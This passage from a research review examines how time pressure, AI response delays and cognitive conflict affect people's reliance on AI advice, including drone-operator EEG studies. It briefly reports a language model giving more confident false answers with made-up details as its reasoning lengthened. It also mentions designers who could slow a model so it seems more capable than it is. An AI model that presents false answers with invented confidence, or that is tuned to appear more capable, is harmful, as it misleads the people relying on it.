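*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* compares two earlier experiments that suggest time pressure may have opposite effects on instant and delayed advice. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start of each task, and people with more time moved further from its wrong predictions. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) showed people the AI's suggestion after they had given an initial answer, and those with more time for the final decision were more likely to follow it.

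In both experiments, people with less time stayed closer to the answer they started with, whether it was the AI's or their own. A shorter checking time could therefore increase overreliance on instant advice but reduce it when the advice comes after people have made their own judgement. But people in a hurry would also keep more of their own mistakes when the AI was right.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested showing AI advice before and after people gave their own answer, with a timer running. Participants played doctors who used a set of logical rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The timer showed a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien, which participants could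 exceed. People who answered before seeing the advice got another 20 seconds to reconsider, so waiting for the advice did not use up their time to check it.

In one experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the timer or without it.

| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 66% | 51% |
| Advice shown with the case: followed inferior advice | 41% | 59% |
| Advice shown with the case: score | 77% | 74% |
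| Advice shown with the case: seconds per alien | 76 | 41 |
| Advice after a first answer: followed inferior advice | 36% | 44% |
| Advice after a first answer: score | 79% | 76% |
| Advice after a first answer: seconds per alien | 79 | 55 |

The timer increased overreliance by 18 points when people saw the advice from the start. It may also have increased it, by 8 points, when the advice came after their own answer, although Cao's result would predict a fall. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how much pressure people feel in each phase, but they did not vary the two phases separately. The two increases are also too uncertain to establish that the timer's effect depended on when the advice appeared.

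An 18-point rise in overreliance lowered the score by only three points, partly because Swaroop and colleagues counted second-best medicines as inferior advice but gave half marks for them. Some of this overreliance was a reasonable way to save time.

Instant advice also let people treat more patients. At the average speeds in the table, a person with the timer could treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes with instant advice and 22 when they had to answer first. Multiplying these numbers by the scores gives about 22 marks with instant advice and 17 when answering first. In a job with a long queue, asking for a first answer could therefore reduce overreliance but still leave more patients without the right treatment.

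In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 159 people, overreliance on instant advice was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, which is not a clear increase. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. People kept up much of their speed after the timer disappeared, which would have hidden some of its effect.

### Emergencies in which the evidence takes time to arrive

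A doctor in a trauma room can't simply take more time to respond. Severe blood loss and brain injury are two of the most common causes of preventable death among badly injured children, and either can worsen while the team deliberates. But the evidence arrives gradually, so an early recommendation is based on less information.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* simulated this situation with 35 clinicians from six health systems. Each clinician worked through 12 cases based on real injured children whose need for treatment had been hard to judge. A recording, 91 seconds long on average, gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings. The clinicians had until 30 seconds after the recording ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

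In some cases, a screen summarised the findings as they came in. In others, it also showed the AI's recommendations once the recording had finished, so clinicians had about 30 seconds to check them. Nine of the 12 recommendations were right. Clinicians were more likely to decide correctly with the summary and recommendations than with no AI, and they took no longer. The summary alone brought no clear improvement over no AI, but the difference between the two kinds of support was not significant either.

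Waiting until the end of the recording let the AI use everything the clinicians had heard, whereas deliberately delaying a drone cue in software does not make the cue any better. The experiment shows that late advice can still be useful with 30 seconds left. But because the simulated patients did not deteriorate and the recommendations always arrived at the end, it does not show whether earlier, less informed advice would have saved more children.

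### Slow advice and short deadlines

Shaw and Nave, Haduong and Smith, and Rosbach and colleagues limited the time for the whole decision and did not change how fast the AI answered. Their findings are about people in a hurry, and would apply equally to someone using an instant AI under a tight deadline. They are no reason to expect that a person with no deadline will check slow advice less carefully.

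When the deadline is fixed, a slow AI shortens the time after the advice and lengthens the time before it by the same amount, so the operator's total time stays the same. The experiment by Cao and colleagues is the most relevant here because it varied the two phases separately. The effect of the time before the first answer depended on the task, but less time after the advice made people less likely to follow it.

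If that result carries over to other tasks, operators will keep more of their own judgements when advice is delayed but the deadline stays the same. Whether that helps depends on how good those judgements are. A drone operator who has correctly recognised a farm vehicle would be less likely to be misled by a false red marker, but one who has mistaken a real target for a farm vehicle would have less time to reconsider after seeing a correct marker.

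## What a fast or slow answer suggests about the AI

Operators may also draw conclusions about an AI from how quickly it answers. They might take a delay as a sign of thorough work, a hard case or a failing network, and so give the advice more or less weight, even when they have the same amount of time to look at the case and check the advice.

### Effort, doubt and malfunction

People interpret each other's speed in at least two ways, according to research reviewed in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020). Critcher and colleagues described two people who each found a wallet full of cash and kept it. Participants judged the one who decided slowly to be less dishonest, because hesitation suggests doubt. Kruger and colleagues showed people two paintings by the same artist, and people preferred whichever one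 had supposedly taken her 18 hours instead of four, taking the extra time as a sign of effort.

A colleague's slow answer deserves less weight if she hesitated because she was unsure, but it may deserve more if she was working on the problem. Effort is reassuring only when the task seems to need it, so someone who takes a minute to add two small numbers doesn't gain credibility. How people interpret a slow AI should therefore depend on how hard they think the task is for a machine.

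### Slow forecasts from colleagues and algorithms

Efendić and colleagues tested this in seven studies with 1,928 people in total. In most of the studies, people imagined doing a job such as forecasting a company's sales, and received predictions from a colleague or from an algorithm called StatCast. The researchers described each prediction as fast ("straight away") or slow ("after a long pause"). In the third study, 486 people rated the predictions' accuracy from 1 to 7.

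| Rated accuracy | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |
| Human colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |

Slowness raised the colleague's rating by 1.51 points and lowered the algorithm's by 0.22. If the differences between each person's ratings are normally distributed, about 80 people in 100 would rate a slow colleague above a fast one, but only about 56 in 100 would rate a fast algorithm above a slow one. The effects for algorithms were about as small in the first two studies. People in those studies also said they were less willing to use an algorithm's predictions when they were slow, but more willing to use a colleague's slow predictions.

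About 81% of people in the third study thought that predicting sales was difficult for a human, while 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. They believed that slow predictions had taken more effort, whether they came from a colleague or an algorithm. When they thought a colleague had made more effort, they rated the prediction as more accurate, but how much effort they thought an algorithm had made was unrelated to their rating. This explains why they did not rate the algorithm's slow predictions higher, but not why they rated them lower. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may take slowness as a sign of a bug, but they did not test this.

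Two more studies, with 100 people each, tested whether difficulty matters. Participants were told that some predictions were easy, because nine or ten useful pieces of information were available, and that others were very difficult, because only one or two were. People judged slow answers more accurate than fast ones when the prediction was difficult. When it was easy, they judged slow answers less accurate in one study and about equally accurate in the other.

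These results combine ratings of colleagues and algorithms. With only about 50 people rating each, speed had no clear effect on the algorithm's ratings in either study, so the reversal is plausible for algorithms but not established. Difficulty may also not be the whole explanation, because people still gave a slow colleague more credit than a slow algorithm after the researchers told them how hard each prediction was. However, they may have thought that even an "easy" prediction was harder for a human.

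In a supplementary study, the researchers varied how they described the adviser's expertise. When they described it as average, people judged slow predictions to be more accurate than fast ones, whether they came from algorithms or humans. Changing the description was therefore enough to reverse the tendency to judge slow algorithms as less accurate.

### Twelve football matches and a bonus

The penalty can also grow with experience. In the fifth study, 236 people rated an algorithm's predictions for 12 matches in the second tier of English football. Some read that the algorithm had made every prediction quickly, and the others read that it had made every prediction slowly.

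| Rated quality | First match | Twelfth match |
|---|---|---|
| Fast algorithm | 4.77 | 4.74 |
| Slow algorithm | 4.33 | 3.96 |

The gap grew from 0.44 to 0.78 points because the slow algorithm's ratings fell. Its users had not discovered it was inaccurate, since the teams had not played the matches yet. An operator who works through hundreds of cases in a shift might react more strongly to speed than these participants did, or might get used to it.

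Most of these studies measured opinions, but in the last one participants could earn money. Two hundred people saw 12 match predictions, each with a response time of either about 1 to 3 seconds or about 11 to 13 seconds. They chose three predictions and earned £0.05 for each one that came true. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of their choices, compared with the roughly 50% expected if speed didn't matter to them. Chance does not explain the difference, even after accounting for each person making three choices.

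The researchers had assigned the response times at random, so speed did not indicate which predictions would come true. People from the United States chose fast predictions 67.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for people from the United Kingdom, who knew the league better. Speed seems to matter more to people who know less about the subject. In the earlier sections, that would be an operator looking at an image she can't read.

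Choosing a prediction for a bonus is a mild form of reliance, because the participants had little to lose and did not have to give up a judgement of their own. They also read about the delays instead of sitting through them.

### Chatbots that start late

Tan and colleagues measured how people reacted to real waits of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before a chat assistant's first word. The assistant, based on GPT-4o, then wrote at the same speed for everyone. During the wait, people saw a pulsing cursor but no message about thinking. After three tasks, the 240 participants rated the answers from 1 to 7.

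People who waited two seconds for answers rated them as less thoughtful (5.76) than people who waited nine seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also rated the answers as less useful than the nine-second group did (6.19 against 6.44). Usefulness ratings after 20 seconds did not clearly differ from either group's. All the groups rated the answers highly, and these differences were about a third of a point or less.

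Tan and colleagues tested seven ratings, and the delay had no clear effect on five of them, including trust. With seven independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one "significant" result about 30% of the time. After a standard correction for this, the effect on thoughtfulness is barely significant and the effect on usefulness is no longer significant.

People also drew different conclusions from the same kind of wait. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 43 thought the AI had been thinking or processing. About 14% suspected a technical fault, most often after the longest waits and in the advice tasks. One of them wondered whether the internet connection had failed. The largest group, 63 people, thought the delay had made little or no difference.

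People can rate an assistant as thoughtful without relying on it. The logged behaviour is the closest measure of reliance, and the delay did not detectably change it. Even copying the assistant's text is an ambiguous sign of reliance, because someone may copy a slogan to improve it. Tan and colleagues also planted no misleading advice, so their experiment can't show whether people accept more errors from a slow assistant.

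Other chatbots display their "thinking" during the wait. In interviews for *Watching AI Think* (2026), people who used such chatbots took the wait as a sign of effort. Some felt that an emotionally supportive chatbot was pausing to consider their needs. Those with a chatbot that offered expertise thought it was working on a better suggestion, and said they trusted it more and were more willing to accept what it suggested. These too are reports of how people felt, so they don't show how people would treat a wrong suggestion.

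### A wait that people could avoid

*Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2023) reports that the longer a partner said it would take to answer, the less people trusted it and the less often they relied on it. Participants could identify the emotions in photographs of faces themselves or leave the question to the partner, which the researchers introduced as an AI, a robot or a human. Before each choice, the partner announced a wait of 1 to 20 seconds. The researchers found this effect among 89 people online and again among 17 students sitting in front of a physical robot.

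In this study, relying on a partner meant letting it answer the question. Participants never saw the partner's answer, so they could not compare it with their own judgement or follow it when it was wrong. They could also avoid the wait by answering themselves, and they usually did. In the online experiment, they chose the AI for 19% of questions and the robot for 28%. Impatience could explain why they avoided slow partners, but it explains the lower trust ratings less well.

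Maehigashi and Yamada averaged the choices of many people before they calculated the online effect on reliance. Averaging removes most of the variation between individuals, which helps make the effect look very strong. The standardised coefficient was −0.72 online, where −1 would be a perfect negative relationship, and −0.39 with the physical robot.

### Slower advice that counted for more

In *Behavioural Aspects of Human-AI Interaction in Theory and Application*, Lebedeva describes an experiment, first published in 2023, that found the opposite. She and three colleagues asked 116 students to estimate the number of chocolate lentils in a glass, the weight of a footballer, and the length of a drive between two German cities. The students gave an estimate, watched a loading bar for 2 or 10 seconds, saw the AI's advice, and gave a second estimate. They earned more for accurate answers. The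 "AI" was a simple program whose advice was always 10% too high or too low.

Half of the students saw only a picture, which the researchers expected to encourage intuition. The other half also received numbers to reason from, such as how many lentils were in a reference glass. Lebedeva and her colleagues predicted that a delay would make the advice more influential when people used intuition and less so when they reasoned.

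| Weight on advice | After 2 seconds | After 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Lentils, picture only | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Lentils, with figures | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Footballers, picture only | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Footballers, with figures | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Driving distances, picture only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Driving distances, with figures | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The slower advice got more weight in every row, but the difference was clear only for the lentils. On average, the delay added 0.05 or 0.06 to the weight whether or not students had figures, so the type of thinking hardly mattered. This average is also uncertain, because the researchers treated each student's nine answers as independent. If those answers had a correlation of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval for the effect would run from just below 0 to about 0.12.

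The students rated the fast advice slightly higher than the slow advice, though the difference could be chance. They may therefore have given the slow advice more weight for some reason other than how good it seemed. The picture disappeared while the loading bar was on screen, so after ten seconds they may have remembered less clearly why they had chosen their first estimate. They also spent two to three seconds longer on their second estimate when the AI had been slow, which suggests that the delay changed how they worked as well as what they thought of the AI.

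Giving the advice more weight was usually sensible, because students who saw only pictures made first estimates that averaged 19% below the true value, while the advice was never more than 10% off. The experiment measured reliance on real advice after real waits, but the advice was too accurate to test overreliance.

### Why the results disagree

| | The wait | What people did | Effect of slowness |
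|---|---|---|---|
| Efendić and colleagues | Described in words or seconds | Rated predictions and chose some for a bonus | Lower ratings and fewer choices |
| Tan and colleagues | 2, 9 or 20 seconds | Worked with a chatbot and rated its answers | Answers seemed more thoughtful, but behaviour hardly changed |
| Maehigashi and Yamada | 1 to 20 seconds, announced beforehand | Chose whether to hand over a question | Less trust and fewer handovers |
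| Lebedeva | 2 or 10 seconds | Revised their own estimates | More weight on the advice |

Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. Forecasting from data looks easy for an algorithm, so a slow forecast may suggest a fault. Improving a letter to a friend, or counting lentils mostly hidden behind others, looks harder. Lebedeva's results fit this explanation loosely. The delay mattered most for the lentils and little for driving distances, which navigation software calculates almost at once. But if slowness on an easy task suggests a fault, slow advice about driving distances should have had less influence than fast advice, and it did not. The students were also least confident in their own lentil estimates, which may have made them easier to influence on that task.

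People also differ in how fast they expect a machine to be. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022), in *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction*, had 202 people talk to a chatbot that answered either instantly or after a delay. The delay gave people who had never used a chatbot a stronger sense of human contact, but gave experienced users a weaker one. By changing this feeling, it made newcomers more interested in using the chatbot and experienced users less interested. The researchers argue that newcomers expect the pace of a conversation between humans, while experienced users expect an instant reply. Age may matter too. According to *The effects of response time on older and young adults' interaction experience* (2025), older adults felt more comfortable with a companion chatbot when it delayed its replies.

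Expectations may also have changed since 2020. Chat assistants now offer modes that reason for longer, so people may have learned to associate waiting with better answers. This could explain why Tan's participants gave slow answers more credit than Efendić's did. It can't explain all the differences, because Park and colleagues had already found in 2019 that people followed good algorithms more when they were slow, and Lebedeva's sessions took place in October and November 2022, before most people had used a chatbot of this kind. To measure the change directly, someone would have to repeat Efendić's studies with people who use these assistants today.

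Finally, the experiments measured different decisions. If an AI announces a wait in advance, people can avoid it by doing the task themselves. Once the wait is over, ignoring the advice saves no time, so the wait no longer gives people a reason to reject it. This may be why slowness reduced reliance in the robot study but not in Lebedeva's. But impatience does not explain Efendić's results, because his participants did not have to wait for the predictions. The length of the delay does not explain them either, because the slow football predictions supposedly took only a little longer than Lebedeva's ten seconds.

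### Whether slowness is good evidence

Speed can be useful evidence about an answer, but what it indicates depends on why the AI was slow. By Bayes' rule:

odds that a slow answer is right = usual odds × P(slow if right) / P(slow if wrong)

Suppose an AI is right on 80% of images. If it takes longer over images it finds hard, it might be slow on 60% of those it gets wrong and 30% of those it gets right. A slow answer would then be right 67% of the time, and the operator should trust it less than usual. Now suppose the AI has a more thorough mode and uses it on images chosen at random. It might then be slow on 60% of the images it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong, and a slow answer would be right 89% of the time. If the delay comes from a busy network, the AI is slow equally often on images it gets right and images it gets wrong, so the delay doesn't help the operator judge the answer.

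Extra thinking time does improve some current language models. *Late but Valuable* (2026) reports a test of Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 1,200 decisions without deadlines. Thinking before answering cut its regret (how far its decisions fell short of the best available) from 0.268 to 0.057. Higher thinking-effort settings made it slower with no detectable further gain.

However, comparing different models by speed would be a mistake. On another 1,200 decisions, Sonnet 5.5 with thinking turned off had a regret of 0.062, about the same as Haiku with thinking on, so Haiku's slower answers did not reflect better judgement than Sonnet's.

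More thinking can also produce wrong answers that sound more certain. In an example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), a small language model, gpt-oss-20b, answered a factual question at different levels of effort. As its reasoning got longer, "maybe in 2005" became "I am fairly sure it's 2005". The researchers found that longer reasoning led the model to attempt more questions and give more false answers, often with made-up details. A user who saw a slow, confident answer would have no sign that the extra time had made it worse.

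### When the slow answer is wrong

If an operator takes a delay as a sign of deliberation, she may give a wrong answer extra credit because it came slowly. The earlier example of the readable image, with an AI that is right 75% of the time, shows how this could cancel the benefit of a longer look. Suppose the delay gives her an extra second to look but also changes how reliable she thinks the AI is:

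| Looking time | Reliability she assumes | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 75% | 30% | 6% |
| 2 seconds | 75% | 50% | 7% |
| 2 seconds | 90% | 23% | 1% |

The extra second helps her reject wrong advice if her opinion of the AI stays the same. But if the delay convinces her that the AI is right 90% of the time, she rejects wrong advice less often than she would have after one second. The two effects cancel out if she comes to believe the AI is right about 87% of the time.

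The measured effects are probably much smaller than this. In the crowd example from the start, an operator counts 40 people and the AI reports 60. For Lebedeva's students who had figures, the delay raised the weight on advice from 0.48 to 0.54. The same increase would move the operator's final answer from 49.6 to 50.8. If 40 was correct, the delay adds about one person to an error of about ten. When the answer must be "target" or "harmless", a shift this small would matter only to operators who were already close to undecided.

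Researchers have tested some of these steps. There is good evidence that people take slowness as a sign of effort, since Efendić's participants did so even for algorithms. The evidence that people think better of an AI when its answers seem to take more effort is mixed. Tan's participants rated slower answers as more thoughtful, which fits the idea, but in Efendić's third study an algorithm's apparent effort was unrelated to how accurate people thought it was. Lebedeva's students relied more on slow advice but did not rate it as better.

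None of these four studies tested whether people follow misleading advice more often when they think the AI has deliberated. Experiments that did include wrong advice tend to suggest that people follow it less when the AI is slow. Park's participants followed bad algorithms somewhat less when the algorithms were slow. In the meal experiment, the group of designs that included a 30-second "processing" message reduced overreliance.

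Srinivasan and Thomason also slowed the interaction down, which reduced overreliance when people's trust in the AI was high. When trust was low, they showed a message for ten seconds before the advice, saying that the AI was thinking. People did not reject less of the correct advice that followed, which suggests that they gave the AI no credit for appearing to deliberate.

These results are reassuring, but the waits may also have given people time to think, which could have hidden a harmful effect of the extra credit. The drone experiment has the same problem. Its operators followed fewer false cues from the slow AI, so if they gave it any credit for deliberating, other effects outweighed it. They may not have given it any, because its delay was at most 1.6 seconds and only about 27% of Tan's participants noticed a two-second delay, although the operators did have a faster AI to compare it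 with.

To separate the effect of extra time from the effect of what people think a delay means, an experiment would need to keep the wait the same and vary the explanation. Every baggage screener could wait five seconds for the software's mark with the X-ray image on screen. Half would read that the software was analysing the bag, and the rest that it was waiting for the network. Both groups would have the same time to check the image, so any difference in how often they followed wrong marks would come from what they thought the delay meant. The experimenters would also need to count how often screeners rejected correct marks, since those who blame the network might become warier of the software in general. The result would matter for software with genuine delays as well as for designers who, as Tan told Washington Square News (2026), could slow a model down to make it seem more powerful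 than it is.

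## Cognitive conflict: how it is measured and whether it protects

The usual signs of cognitive conflict are slower answers, lower confidence, changes of mind, and stronger midfrontal theta activity (brain waves at 4 to 8 Hz). Each of these can occur without conflict, and an operator who shows all of them can still give the wrong answer.

### Slower, less confident and reversed answers

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) measured the first three signs in one experiment. The 81 participants read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. A synthetic voice then gave a diagnosis, supposedly from an AI, that either confirmed or contradicted theirs, and they chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence again.

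People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. They also took longer to decide after a contradiction. Their confidence rose when the AI agreed but barely changed when it contradicted them, so one of the three signs of conflict hardly appeared. This may be because people who switched to the AI's diagnosis became more confident and those who kept their own became less confident, so the changes canceled out in the average.

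A change of mind is good evidence that someone had a judgement of their own and gave it up. But counting changes only detects conflicts in which people end up following the advice, so it misses a drone operator who considers a false red marker and rejects it. A change of mind also doesn't show that the advice did harm. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues did not score the diagnoses for correctness, so we can't tell from their figures whether people were right to switch.

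Slow answers are harder to interpret because they can have causes other than conflict. In the first X-ray experiment by van Maanen and colleagues, people took 125 milliseconds longer to answer when the advice was wrong, which may reflect conflict. But they also took 149 milliseconds longer over images without a fracture, perhaps because they had to search the whole limb before ruling one out. In the second experiment, wrong advice had no clear effect on speed. People were also slower whenever the advice came from an AI, and the researchers, based on their model, attribute this to caution.

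A difficult image can make someone slow and unsure even without advice. Slowness or doubt therefore suggests conflict only if people show less of it on the same images when the advice is correct.

### Activity over the front of the head

Brain recordings seem to measure cognitive conflict more directly. EEG studies have repeatedly found stronger activity in the *theta band*, at 4 to 8 cycles per second, when people face two competing responses. A standard example is the Stroop task, in which someone sees the word "red" printed in blue and has to name the ink colour.

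But people also take longer on conflict trials, and theta activity tends to be stronger on slow trials of any kind. In *A thin line between conflict and reaction time effects*, Beldzik and Ullsperger (2024) tried to separate the effects of conflict and slowness using recordings from 35 people who did the Stroop task and a similar one with coloured dots. People took an average of 728 milliseconds to answer when there was conflict and 641 when there was none, and theta was stronger with conflict.

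When the researchers then selected trials so that the average response times matched, at about 674 milliseconds, the difference in theta became weaker but did not disappear. When they grouped the trials by speed, the difference was clear only among the fastest answers. They may have missed smaller differences because they recorded the EEG inside an MRI scanner, which adds noise. Still, a rise in theta on slow trials could mostly reflect the extra time. They also analysed only correct answers, so the results don't cover conflicts that people resolved wrongly.

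Other studies have found conflicting results on how theta relates to speed. *Target Amplification and Distractor Inhibition* lists some experiments in which people with a larger theta response to conflict slowed down more, some in which they slowed down less, and some in which there was no relationship.

The situations that cause conflict also vary from person to person. *Beyond uniformity* describes an experiment in which people weighed possible rewards against possible punishments. Theta was stronger in high-conflict situations only when the researchers identified those situations from each person's own behaviour. A false cue would likewise cause conflict for some people and not others. If a drone operator has already mistaken a farm vehicle for a target, a false red marker matches her judgment and causes no conflict. An average over all false cues mixes cases like hers with cases where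 the operator and the cue disagree.

### Doubt that doesn't change the answer

People can register a conflict and still give the wrong answer. De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011), in *Biased but in Doubt*, showed this using problems without AI, in which the misleading cue was a stereotype. In one problem, researchers had drawn a person called Jo at random from a group of 995 women and 5 men. Jo was finishing an engineering degree and liked beer and loud music. The description suggests a man, but the numbers make a woman much more likely.

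The 247 students in this experiment solved 20% of the problems in which the description and the numbers conflicted, compared with 95% when both pointed to the same answer. Students who got the conflicting problems wrong were about 10% less confident on them than on the non-conflicting ones. This drop in confidence also appeared when the researchers looked only at the first problem each student answered, so it did not depend on noticing a pattern.

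De Neys and colleagues conclude that people sensed something was wrong with the tempting answer but failed to suppress it. They also consider that people may have weighed the numbers against the description and found the description more persuasive. Either way, the conflict made people who answered wrongly less confident but did not correct their answers. The few students who solved their first conflicting problem were about as confident as those who had started with an easy one. Lower confidence was therefore more a sign of failure than of successful resistance, although the researchers warn that there were few correct answers.

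Doubt is more useful to someone who can act on it. A baggage screener can open the bag, and some of the veterinary radiologists who reported a critical finding the AI had missed wanted a colleague's opinion. But the drone operators could only press one of two buttons before the reticle disappeared.

### Hesitating past the deadline

When answers have a deadline, people can fail by hesitating too long. Suppose a drone operator sees 100 false cues. With an instant AI, she follows 50 and rejects 50. With a delayed AI, she follows 30, rejects 50, and runs out of time on the other 20. Her accuracy on the cues she answers rises from 50% to 63%, but she still identifies only 50 objects correctly. An experimenter who excluded the unanswered cues would report a benefit that doesn't exist.

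Baker and colleagues do not say how many answers came too late with each AI in the 2026 drone experiment, or whether the 61.1% accuracy with the slow AI's false cues counts late answers as errors or excludes them. The slow AI gave operators less time after the cue, so it probably caused more late answers if it made people hesitate.

How much a miss matters depends on what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If a drone can't fire without approval, an operator who hesitates over a farm vehicle spares it. An operator who hesitates over an incoming missile may lose the chance to stop it. If delaying misleading advice made operators hesitate instead of following it, that would be an improvement in the drone case but might make no difference in the missile case.

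### Operators who followed the false cue

The 2025 drone experiment is the group's most detailed study of brain activity when people follow a false cue. The cues were instant, and when they were false, operators in the dim scene were right on 43.5% of trials. Baker and colleagues compared trials where operators followed the cue with those where they resisted it. They use the labels "succumbers" and "resisters", but the same person could succumb on one trial and resist on the next.

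Between 0.25 and 0.3 seconds after the reticle appeared, electrodes towards the back of the head picked up a response typical of early visual processing. This response differed between targets and non-targets, even when the operator went on to follow the false cue. Electrodes over the front of the head picked up a sharper deflection around the button press when operators resisted the cue than when they followed it.

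The researchers infer that the operators' brains registered the object correctly and that the bias acted later, when the operators used what they had seen to make a decision. They interpret the flatter frontal signal as a failure to detect the conflict, which they call "executive collapse".

If this is right, the information has already reached the brain of an operator who complies blindly, so a sharper image would help less than one might expect. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a related problem, "looking-but-not-seeing", in which people follow wrong automated advice although they have accessed enough information to reject it. Opening the right page does not show that someone took in what was on it, but a brain recording could in principle show whether they did.

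However, a simpler possible explanation for the visual difference is that the brain was responding to the colour of the reticle. When the cue was false, every target had a blue reticle and every non-target had a red one. Trials with correct cues could settle this, because the colours are the other way round. The difference between targets and non-targets should reverse on those trials if the brain was responding to the colour, and stay the same if it was responding to the object. Baker and colleagues show the difference only for false cues.

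There were also few trials to compare. If the AI was wrong about 16% of the time, as the experiment's accuracy figures imply, each of the 17 operators saw about 24 false cues in the dim scene. Splitting these by object type and by whether the operator followed the cue leaves four to eight trials per person in each group. Single-trial EEG is very noisy, and the researchers report no statistical test of either the visual or the frontal comparison. They also say in one passage that frontal and motor signals were the most useful to their classifier in the dim scene, but their table lists mostly visual signals at about 0.27 seconds.

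The frontal result is an average waveform, so it does not measure theta either, and the researchers do not report theta power for the two kinds of trial. Even a reliable frontal difference would not show that conflict protects people. An operator with a clear view of a farm vehicle has a strong reason to disagree with the red marker, so she is more likely both to experience conflict and to resist, even if the conflict does not cause the resistance.

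### How the EEG classifier works

For the 2026 experiment with fast and slow AIs, Baker and colleagues built a classifier that tried to tell from an operator's EEG whether the object was a target. They call it the "2D Adaptive Riemannian Oracle". It worked as follows:

1. It took one second of EEG from each trial, from 0.2 seconds before the reticle appeared to 0.8 seconds after.
2. It used 16 electrodes over the middle and back of the head. For every pair of electrodes, it calculated how closely the two signals rose and fell together. With the strength of each signal, this gave 136 numbers per trial.
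3. It compared these numbers with the operator's average pattern, using a branch of geometry suited to such tables of numbers.
4. It learned a boundary between targets and non-targets. Only trials that the operator had answered correctly counted in this step, so that the classifier would not learn from the operator's mistakes.
5. For a new trial, it predicted "target" or "non-target". The further the trial lay from the boundary, the more confident the prediction.

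| Accuracy with false cues | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| EEG classifier | 70.1% | 75.8% |

With both AIs, the classifier identified objects more accurately than the operators whose brain activity it used. With the fast AI, it can't have done this just by detecting the reticle's colour. The colour matched the object on about 86% of the classifier's training trials, so a classifier that had only learned to tell red from blue would have been wrong about nearly every false cue. A classifier that had only detected which button the operator pressed would have scored 50.2%, the same as the operators. The classifier seems to have picked up some information about the object itself.

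The researchers also chose which trials to use based on how well the classifier separated targets from non-targets. They divided the session into early, middle and late phases and tried several limits on the operator's response time, such as 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 seconds or no limit. They then selected the phase and limit that gave the best separation.

Choosing the best result after the fact can inflate accuracy. Three phases and five limits give 15 combinations. A classifier that only guesses, tested on 15 separate sets of 50 trials, would average 50% overall but about 62% on its best set. The inflation here would be smaller because the sets overlap. Baker and colleagues report testing the classifier on trials it had not learned from, which is a good safeguard, but they do not say whether they also excluded those trials when choosing the phase and limit.

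In the group's September study, people took 1.40 seconds on average to answer in the dim scene, so a 0.8-second limit would also exclude most trials. If the 70.1% is based only on the remaining trials, it applies to unusually quick answers.

### A recording that ends before the lie

Baker and colleagues argue that the classifier "adapted" to the two kinds of failure. With the fast AI, it mostly selected short limits, such as 0.8 seconds, which they interpret as capturing the operator's perception before blind compliance began. With the slow AI, it selected longer limits, which they interpret as capturing delayed cognitive conflict.

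The EEG segment ends at 0.8 seconds, before the slow cue came at 0.9 to 1.6 seconds, so the classifier can't have captured a conflict with advice the operator had not yet seen.

The longer limits don't change this, because they apply to the operator's response time, not to the length of the recording. A limit of 1.5 seconds includes trials that the operator answered at 1.4 seconds, but the classifier still uses only the first 0.8 seconds of each. It may have selected longer limits with the slow AI simply because people waited for the cue and gave fewer quick answers.

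*Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* (Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann, 2025) suggests when a response to the cue might have appeared. In the experiment, 34 people decided whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and then saw what an AI had supposedly decided. When the AI's decision differed from their own, the EEG response was stronger from 322 to 422 milliseconds after the decision appeared, and again from 500 to 900 milliseconds. If the drone operators responded at a similar pace, the response to a disagreement with the slow AI would have appeared between about 1.2 and 2.5 seconds after the reticle.

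The recordings could have captured a disagreement with the fast AI, whose cue came with the reticle. But the researchers left out the frontal electrodes, where they expected signs of conflict, to avoid interference from the eyes and facial muscles. They also do not report frontal activity, response times or confidence separately for the two AIs. The experiment therefore does not directly measure conflict for either one.

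The 75.8% more plausibly reflects what operators perceived before the cue. That would still be valuable, because a record of what someone perceived before the advice arrived could later show that they had followed the advice against their own perception. The researchers could check this interpretation. If it is right, the classifier should be about equally accurate on trials with false and correct slow cues, as long as the objects are equally hard, because nothing on the screen distinguishes the two kinds of cue until the colour appears.

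The difference between 70.1% and 75.8% could be due to chance, so it doesn't need to be explained by compliance and conflict. There were so few false cues that a 95% confidence interval for the 5.7-point difference would run from about −1 to 12 points, even if every trial were independent.

A better test may be possible with the existing data. The group recorded EEG continuously from 32 electrodes, including frontal ones, so the recordings should include the activity after the slow cue. The researchers could take segments that start when the colour changes and compare theta after false and correct cues on trials with similar response times. With about 15 false slow cues per operator, they would probably detect only a large difference.

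### A stricter test with 23 people

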